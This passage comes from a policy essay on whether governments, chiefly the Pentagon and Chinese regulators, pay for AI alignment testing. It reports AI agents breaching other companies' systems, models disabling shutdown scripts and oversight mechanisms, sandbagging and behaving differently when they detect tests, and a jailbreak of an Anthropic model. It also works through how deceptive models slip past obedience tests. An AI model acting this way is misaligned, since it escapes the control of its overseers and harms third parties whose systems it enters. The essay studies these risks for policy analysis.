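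The other is the Responsible AI Office, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office. It began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. The losses at the two offices were not necessarily decisions about AI. The testing office was cut eight months before the AI strategy, and the resignation scheme and return-to-office order were broad staffing measures. Still, Hegseth ordered faster deployment after shrinking the testing office, which was best placed to examine the results.

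Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but he and Kane do not oppose military AI. They say removing many of the barriers is long overdue. They would let new models pass provisional security checks faster, while keeping a separate, independent evaluation of what each model does and how it fails. A single board that can waive either the security checks or the evaluation may overlook that they serve different purposes.

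On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. More vendors can help safety, because a military that depends on one vendor can't easily reject its model. But if each vendor releases a new model every four months, the Pentagon must assess 24 models a year instead of three. At two weeks each, that takes 48 weeks of testing instead of six. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities.

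The Pentagon fills the gap by relying on the vendors' own benchmarks. Vendors know their models well, but they also want to sell them, and their tests may not cover the data, tools and permissions a military adds later.

The most recent public accuracy figures for one such system, Maven, date from 2024. In an evaluation by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Two years later, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. AI had improved greatly by then, so Maven may have overtaken the analysts, but nobody outside the program can check.

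Human review offers less protection as the pace rises. Intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 officers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer could notice an obvious mistake in that time, but probably not that a system had been favouring one kind of target for weeks.

The Pentagon also missed Hegseth's early-July deadline for first demonstrations of seven leading AI projects, including drone swarms and agents that help manage battles. By mid-August it had made no public statement about their progress. Nothing suggests that safety testing caused the delay. Kane and Chaudhry point to shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and evaluators, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. These shortages would also hold back a military that wanted to be careful.

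### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy soon conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, a major supplier. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

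On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that no American company had received such a designation before.

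The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military may carry out, and that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Anthropic wanted assurances about the two uses it had ruled out. Kane and Chaudhry think Anthropic's position implied that the government could not be trusted to police itself. They see problems in letting a private company decide such questions, but they also say the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim that it alone should judge proper use.

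The dispute was mainly about limits on use, and the ban on mass surveillance guards against misuse, not misalignment. The ban on autonomous warfare is more closely related to alignment, because a person who must approve each attack has a chance to catch a misaligned system before it kills anyone. Removing that person makes any remaining misalignment more dangerous.

The Pentagon's fear of its supplier is also partly about alignment. A model that secretly served its maker's aims would not be pursuing its military operators' intentions. A government worried about this has a strong reason to pay for tests of hidden behaviour on every vendor's models. Excluding one vendor does not protect the Pentagon against hidden behaviour in the other eight vendors' models, so the episode is better evidence that it values control over its suppliers than that it is willing to pay for alignment.

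Courts have reached different conclusions about the designation because Hegseth used two separate laws. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), one law was at issue in a San Francisco case and the other in a Washington case. The San Francisco court temporarily blocked one designation in March. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other. MeriTalk reported that the appeals judges weighed a "contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

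In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled that designation unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, so the Pentagon's restrictions survived under the second law. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review.

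Despite what he wrote about speed, Hegseth was willing to lose some capability for the principle that the military should be free to use what it buys. The Pentagon ordered the removal of a model it was using in a war, and Horowitz asks how the country gains from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology. Vendors have learned that they can lose contracts for restricting how the military uses their products, but nobody has yet shown them that they would lose contracts for poor alignment.

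### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The claim was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation based on four sources familiar with the episode.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the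 air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

CNN relied on anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. If the account is right, the chatbot gave a wrong answer and people did not check it adequately. Nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot was pursuing a goal of its own.

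The second use of AI made the mistake harder to notice, because a report in the usual format looks as if a trained analyst has already checked it, while a chatbot's answer invites doubt. Officials caught the error only at the last moment. CNN found that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

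Long testing alone would not have solved this problem. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Patriot had been tested for decades and had a much narrower job than a chatbot. Kane and Chaudhry cite a Defense Science Board inquiry, which found that operators had no way to question their sensor data when the system's assumptions failed. Checks have to continue after a system enters service, and the people doing them need enough time and information to dispute its output.

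The episode is indirect but discouraging evidence about alignment. A false claim about cargo is fairly easy to check by comparing it with the manifest and the original intercepts, but no single document would expose a misaligned system that slanted many small judgements. If the military almost missed an error that was fairly easy to check, it is unlikely to be catching subtler ones. The public also learned about the near-miss only months later, through a leak, so other near-misses could remain secret.

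### What Congress has done

Congress has tried to add some of the missing checks. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provided for a protected environment for testing AI, a team drawn from several offices to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for overseeing them. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had set up none of them.

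The same act also wrote faster security approval into law, through continuous monitoring and through agencies accepting each other's reviews. Yet in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported getting an authorisation in under six months. The Pentagon may therefore have failed to create the testing bodies because it is bad at carrying out reforms, even ones it wants, and not because it is hostile to testing. Still, while the slow start on deployment has lost the Pentagon time, the slow start on evaluation has left it using models it has not independently checked.

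The act also directed the Pentagon to establish a national security AI institute at a university, but its purpose is training and basic research, not testing models before they enter service. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federal research centres, some of it outside the Pentagon. Testers would compare AI with human analysts on classified data, attack the systems to find weaknesses, and repeat the work for every new version. They would also measure how carefully officers review AI recommendations at wartime speed. Most of this would test reliability. To test alignment, they would also need to check whether models behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

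More legislation may follow. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law. Nguyen wants Congress to enact the assurance standard and fund the people, computing power and independent evaluation it requires. Legislation would put the tests outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. It may not be enough, since the three missing bodies were already in a statute. Members of Congress may also have to withhold something the Pentagon wants, as Kennedy did when he stopped shipping nuclear weapons to Europe.

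## Does fear of losing control make states more careful?

One argument is that states will take alignment seriously out of self-interest, even in the middle of a race. A government whose AI disobeys it could lose control of its army, which is worse than the loss of customers a company would face. If military and political leaders were frightened of their own AI, Congress would have less need to push the Pentagon.

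### Obedience and the monopoly of force

An army is useful only if its units act and stop on orders. A brigade that attacks a day early can ruin a campaign, and one that keeps shooting after a ceasefire can restart a war. An AI system that chose its own targets would cause the same trouble faster. It might also cause it everywhere at once, because five hundred drones running one model could all have learned the same wrong goal, whereas that many soldiers seldom mutiny at the same moment.

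Governments also depend on being the only body in the country that can use force on a large scale. Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons in Europe served that interest. An AI system that controlled weapons, police records or military communications and ignored the government would threaten it much as a rebel army would.

Leaders who take the danger of losing control seriously will keep AI they distrust out of important jobs. A state's ability to align its AI then limits how much it can use that AI, so even a government that cares only about beating its rivals has a reason to fund alignment.

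But rulers fear disobedient people too. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and generals may stage a coup. A ruler might see a 5% chance of a coup over the next decade if human officers command the palace guard, and a 2% chance of losing control if AI does. Fear of disobedience would then lead this ruler to rely more on AI. The comparison leaves out how bad each outcome would be. People can overthrow the leaders of a coup but may be unable to remove an AI system that resists correction. The ruler does have a strong reason to pay for an AI guard that obeys even orders human soldiers would refuse.

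### Why autocrats may fear AI more and hear less about it

An elected leader who loses control of an important AI system will probably lose the next election, while an autocrat whose security forces stop obeying may end up in prison or dead. Autocrats are also more likely to build AI into the censorship and surveillance that keep them in power, where a disobedient system could hurt them most. Chinese officials, for instance, have warned publicly about AI escaping human control.

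A general fear of AI does little to help a leader who never learns that a particular system is faulty, and people who work for autocrats take a risk when they report bad news. Suppose an engineer finds that a surveillance model behaves differently when it detects a test, and the report must pass through five levels of officials to reach the leader. If each official passes it on 90% of the time, the leader has about a 59% chance of hearing it. If fear of punishment lowers each official's rate to 70%, the leader's chance falls to about 17%. Autocrats can improve the odds by having several agencies watch each other. If the report goes through two independent chains, where each official still passes it on 70% of the time, the chance rises to about 31%.

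Bad news also sometimes fails to reach leaders in elected governments. People warned about the SRAM-A missile for 16 years before Cheney took it off alert bombers. The US government's AI safety centre, CAISI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That could bring a warning to the president sooner, or give political staff a chance to soften it first. In democracies, bad news can also come out through leaks and the press, which is how the public learned about the Chinese ship.

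### Officers who urge caution

Some American officers have publicly urged care. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in spring 2026 that troops must be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Bradley can imagine AI choosing targets, but wants people to be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". This is close to a definition of alignment, but it also covers recognition errors, such as a drone mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

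Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, thinks the public underestimates how cautiously the US military approaches new technology. She argues that commanders want their missions to succeed, so they want lethal force at scale but also want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and misidentified targets. That motive protects less against misalignment that commanders can't see.

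A cautious commander also doesn't ensure that subordinates are careful. The analyst whose AI-generated report nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship worked in Bradley's command. During the Iran war, Air Force special operations troops used AI to convert top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, so they could share it more easily with drone operators. A mistake in the conversion could expose a source.

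Other leaders in Bradley's command described AI mainly as a way to cut routine work and support operators' judgement. A Pentagon official, responding to Bradley's remarks, instead emphasised tools that help troops find targets and strike them sooner. Hegseth, who outranks them all, had said in January that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". An admiral can influence how troops use a model, but Hegseth decides how much the Pentagon tests it first.

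### The June ban on Anthropic's models

The US government's actions in 2026 are better evidence than speeches because some of them placed a burden on someone. They began after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. By early May the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models that federal, state and local governments use, which would have put the work on the government itself, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

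Before the end of May, President Trump called off the signing of an AI order because he feared it would hinder America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees this order and NSPM-11 as signs of a more cautious government. But the caution was fairly narrow. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the order relied on voluntary cooperation and focused more on cybersecurity and national security than on broader AI safety.

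On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

The government's stated worry was misuse. The directive gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly persuaded Fable 5 to perform hacking tasks it should have refused. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos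 AI models* describes a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would misuse such models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

Observers have suggested other motives for the ban, none of which involves a model that disobeyed its operators. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and a belief that the ban continued the quarrel over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the ban "baffling" because the administration was also willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

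The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, based that decision on an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A model could be aligned in this sense and still disobey its users.

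The ban mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers. Cyber defenders in partner countries also lost access, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Federal agencies that used Mythos presumably went without it for two weeks, a small loss because other companies' models remained available. The ban shows that the government will abruptly give up a strong model if it fears an enemy could use it. The quick reversal suggests that officials had no settled way to judge how dangerous the model was. Without good tests, frightened officials may go back and forth between banning a model and allowing it, while learning little about its alignment.

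### The August response to rogue agents

The next alarm was about AI systems acting outside their instructions, in ways their operators had not intended. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic that its models had breached other companies' systems. In early August Meta became the third major developer to report such a breach. According to an account relayed by Fortune (2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accidentally gained internet access during a hacking test, broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. These incidents fall far short of a severe loss of control.

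White House officials invited the leading developers to a meeting on 4 August. The meeting followed the breaches, but its planned focus was how to measure the hacking abilities of American models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). Officials had just finished the voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June. The framework lets companies give agencies early access to models with advanced hacking skills, and the agencies then run classified tests. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House still had not released the framework more than a month later. In *As AI models break free, White House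 works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reports that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

A hacking test measures how much damage a model could do, but not whether it would stay within its orders. The alarm was about loss of control, but the known part of the government's response dealt with capabilities that matter mostly for misuse and security. The secret part could include tests of obedience.

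The government also reacted less forcefully than it had in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a suspected jailbreak. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company, it said little in public except that officials were monitoring the matter. The two cases aren't entirely comparable, because OpenAI's agents were part of an internal test and there was no product to withdraw. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also visited the White House in late July, and officials may have applied pressure in private. Still, the difference suggests that the administration was more afraid of foreign spies using American AI than of the AI itself.

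Classified tests use government staff and computing power, though the secrecy makes it hard to tell how much. The Center for American Progress argues that the June ban turned the voluntary framework into licensing in practice, because companies now know that officials can ban a model that worries them. If so, the government has a powerful way to stop a misaligned model, but it still has to look for misalignment.

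### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). This time loss of control was an explicit concern. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to try to ensure that their tools did not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". They also agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended, which is close to checking alignment.

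In December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

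The White House says the controls are meant to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the companies' promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, which creates a milder version of the conflict of interest that Drell's panel found in nuclear weapons reviews.

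The companies will pay for the teams and the auditors. None of the deadlines applies to a federal agency, so the Pentagon could retrain an audited model and use it without a new audit. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which has argued for slower development, called it only "a start".

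Voters' fears may have mattered more than Trump's own. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and Trump signed the agreement five weeks before the midterm elections. A president who wants to reassure voters needs a visible agreement, but one who is himself afraid of losing control of AI also needs to know what the auditors find, so he would have a reason to set them a deadline.

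### What fear can buy

Fear affects policy only if leaders believe in the danger, and the people who warn them disagree about what it is. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) cites Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI will exterminate humanity above 10%. Biddle finds such warnings vague and thinks they distract from the near-miss involving a Chinese ship, where people were directly supervising the AI that misled them. The near-miss shows that ordinary errors deserve urgent attention, but fixing them would do little about misalignment.

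Frightened leaders may also choose the wrong protection. After the breaches in July, American politicians proposed a law that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. A kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system can't prevent the shutdown. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. A switch also gives enemies something to attack. A military might resist it, as it resisted locks on nuclear weapons, because the weapon might fail when needed.

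Obedience tests have a similar weakness. Suppose that out of every 100 models a ministry considers, 90 obey their operators, 7 disobey openly, and 3 are deceptive and obey only when they detect a test. A simple test would reject the 7 and pass the other 93. The share that would disobey in real use would fall from 10% to about 3%, which is a large improvement. But if the ministry forgot that the test can't detect deceptive models and gave the models that passed four times as much power to do harm, the expected harm would be almost 30% higher than if it had never tested them.

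Leaders can also fear a rival's AI more than their own. Trump called off the May order because of America's lead over China. The day after the June ban, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and advertised it as free of borders. With each such release, governments seem to have more to lose by holding back. A frightened government might then speed up its own program, or sabotage its rival's, without making its own AI any safer.

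### A commander's choice

Suppose a commander expects a cyberattack on an air base within two days and has two AI models that could defend it. The older one, which engineers tested for three months, has a 70% chance of stopping the attack and a 1% chance of seriously disobeying orders, for example by pursuing the attackers into a neutral country's power grid. The newer one has an 85% chance of stopping the attack, but nobody has tested whether it obeys orders.

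If a successful attack does 1 unit of harm and serious disobedience does D units, the newer model reduces the expected harm from the attack by 0.15 and adds (u − 0.01) × D in expected harm from disobedience, where u is its chance of disobeying. The commander should therefore use the newer model only if u is below 0.01 + 0.15/D.

The better choice also depends on the enemy's AI. Suppose that against an enemy with the newest AI, the older model would stop only 50% of attacks and the newer one 80%. The newer model's advantage would double to 30 percentage points. The table shows the highest chance of disobedience at which the newer model is still the better choice.

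| Harm from disobedience, compared with a successful attack | Enemy has ordinary tools | Enemy has the newest AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16% | 31% |
| 3 times as bad | 6% | 11% |
| 10 times as bad | 2.5% | 4% |
| 100 times as bad | 1.2% | 1.3% |

A commander who thinks the newer model has a 10% chance of disobeying, and that disobedience would be three times as bad as a successful attack, should keep the older model against an ordinary enemy but switch to the newer one against an enemy with the newest AI. If he isn't sure what the enemy has, switching makes sense only if he is at least 80% confident that it has the newest AI. An exaggerated intelligence report could make him that confident and so lead him to take a larger risk with his own AI.

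The commander might have time for a one-day obedience test. With the same mix of models as in the ministry's example, passing the test would lower the chance of disobedience from 10% to about 3%. That would justify the newer model if disobedience is three times as bad as a successful attack. If disobedience is ten times as bad, the newer model is justified only against an enemy with the newest AI. If disobedience is a hundred times as bad, as it might be for a system with access to nuclear weapons, the commander should keep the older model in both cases.

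Personal incentives can also change the choice. The commander will be blamed if the base's defences fail, while much of the harm from disobedience would fall on the neutral country and on diplomats. Suppose the true harm from disobedience is ten times that of a successful attack, but the commander counts only three-tenths of the harm from disobedience. Against an ordinary enemy, the highest risk the commander will accept then rises from 2.5% to 6%, and the commander will switch after a successful one-day test even though the country would be better off with the older model.

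A third option may be to confine the newer model to the base's own network and require an officer's approval for anything outside it. Suppose these restrictions lower its chance of stopping an ordinary enemy's attack to 80% but prevent four-fifths of the serious disobedience. If the chance of such disobedience is 10% without them and the harm is three times that of a successful attack, the expected harm is 0.26, counting a successful attack as 1, compared with 0.33 for the older model and 0.45 for the unrestricted newer one. The commander can choose this option only if engineers built and tested the restrictions before the crisis, when the danger seemed less urgent and the money could have gone to something else.

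## What do the Chinese government's statements and rules show?

Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must stay controllable. A government gives up almost nothing by saying this, so their speeches are weak evidence that China would accept slower or less capable AI in return for alignment. The strongest evidence would be a case in which officials held back a useful product because they doubted it would obey its operators.

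| Kind of evidence | What it costs the state |
|---|---|
| Speeches and essays | Very little, though leaders may find it awkward to contradict them later |
| Guidance | Officials' time, since companies can ignore it |
| Institutions | Salaries and computing power |
| Binding rules | Time and money for companies that the state wants to succeed |
| Enforcement | A late or cancelled product |

Chinese officials' statements about AI safety are harder to interpret because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* may mean models that obey instructions or chatbots that avoid forbidden political subjects. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society report on a conference in Shanghai, technology analyst Paul Triolo writes that in China the word has more often meant public safety and social stability than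 preventing loss of control of AI.

### What leaders have said

Xi Jinping has twice made AI the subject of a Politburo study session, in October 2018 and April 2025. At these sessions, experts brief the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, and Xi then gives instructions. Lower officials treat the published summary as a guide to what their superiors want. Both times, Xi asked for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". In 2025 he also asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

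Safety was a secondary theme, however. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research institute, recalled the two sessions in *Accurately Grasping the Frontiers and Competitive Landscape of AI* (Yu, 2026) and summed up Xi's message as a question of whether China could seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution.

In January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He was presenting AI safety as a way to make faster progress, and he also warned against unrestrained competition between countries. But he was speaking to foreign politicians and investors, and he did not say what China would spend on safety.

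Xi went further in July 2026, when he gave his first keynote in the nine-year history of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Triolo calls these remarks groundbreaking and reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked about having written them.

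A year earlier, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) had proposed two signs to look for at the 2025 conference: whether top leaders engaged seriously with the safety of frontier models, and whether concrete commitments followed. Xi's speech showed the first sign, though a year after that conference. Most of his concrete offers in Shanghai, such as 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years, did not concern the safety of frontier models.

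Official documents then repeated his words. A commentary on a Party website in July, a government framework in September and a Party essay in November all contain an identical sentence about building laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. Because they repeat the same text, together they count as one signal of concern. The repetition still matters, because a Chinese official who wants money for safety testing can now quote the country's leader in the request.

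### Two essays in the Party's journal

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the twice-monthly theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. Officials can learn from its printed essays which ideas the Party finds acceptable. The essays carry less authority than a speech by Xi or a formal Party decision, but more than the commentaries on the journal's website.

*How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) appeared in the printed issue of 16 November 2026, signed without a title or post. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and perhaps even threaten human survival. The article thus describes both misalignment and loss of control.

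Eleven days later the journal's website published an extract, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (Qiushi's website, 2026). The editors cut the essay's proposals but kept its warning, so they probably included the warning deliberately.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. It adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The translation is also open to dispute. "Intelligence explosion" usually means AI rapidly improving itself, but some Chinese readers understand the original phrase more loosely, as a burst of progress. The warning about AI's goals is the same under either translation.

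Sheehan was judging the strength of the essay's language, but the essay proposes few expensive measures. Qing Yuan discusses loss of control in one sentence, after deepfakes and automated attacks on city water and power systems. The proposed remedies include red lines that nobody may cross, but Qing Yuan also wants industry to have room to experiment and does not call for slower development. Because distrust between the great powers has blocked work on military AI, Qing Yuan would begin international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

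Six months earlier, *Qiushi* had printed Yu's essay, which is mainly about competition. Yu runs the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. He was pleased that the time between versions of the best models had shrunk from months to weeks, because this meant Chinese teams could match or overtake their rivals within one or two versions. The danger he described in most detail was a popular AI agent nicknamed "Crayfish", which had unclear limits on its permissions and could leak private information or follow instructions planted by strangers.

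Both essays discuss AI that improves itself. Yu uses "self-evolution" to partly explain why progress is speeding up and China can catch up, while Qing Yuan cites it as a reason why nobody can predict what the most advanced agents will be able to do.

These statements don't show that the Party changed its mind between May and November. Yu wrote about competition because his subject was the competitive landscape, and the journal could consistently publish both views. In July, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and within days *Qiushi*'s website published *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026). Zhong compared the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

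In the commentary, Zhong treated loss of control as a real risk and blamed it partly on the United States, which in Zhong's view leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Zhong also faulted the European Union for regulating so strictly that it discourages innovation. Because a Chinese official can use a warning about runaway AI to criticize the United States, the warning is weaker evidence of fear.

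Other officials seem to worry more about what people will do with AI. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing more immediately fears people using AI to tear society apart, and notes that China had dismissed American warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering". Chen's fear resembles the American one behind the June ban on Anthropic's models. Such a fear gives a state good reason to defend its networks, and perhaps to build stronger hacking models of its own, but little reason to check whether those models follow instructions.

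### From a future danger to a present one

China's most detailed official guidance on loss of control comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency that regulates and censors the internet.

In the first version of the framework, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. Framework 2.0, published in 2025, added a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence to the scenario. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

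TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some misalignment as already happening. Its list of risks inherent in AI models includes taking permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down and models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It attributes unreliable safety mechanisms partly to insufficient alignment during training, and recognises that deceptive behaviour makes safety tests less valid. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) also highlights this warning.

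The Chinese government's technical advisers understand misalignment, including the possibility that a model behaves differently when nobody is watching. If the government skimped on alignment, it could not claim that it didn't know about the problem.

Framework 3.0 is also about economic growth. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and wants regulators to use sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can try out new products and make mistakes. The framework's safety risks include illegal content and foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips, so an official could spend a whole budget on the listed risks without funding any alignment tests.

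The framework sets no penalties, and officials acknowledge gaps in carrying it out. In *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (China National Radio's website, 2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, says that China still urgently needs routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails. Another official describes the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results and regulators do spot checks. If China built that system and used it to test for deceptive behaviour, it would be taking on a substantial part of the alignment tax.

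The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. These measures are mostly meant to keep agents controllable, so an agent could meet all of them and still have learned the wrong goal.

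### Who can demand a test?

In February 2025, at the time of an international AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It describes itself as China's counterpart to the government institutes that test frontier models in Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It did not test models, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

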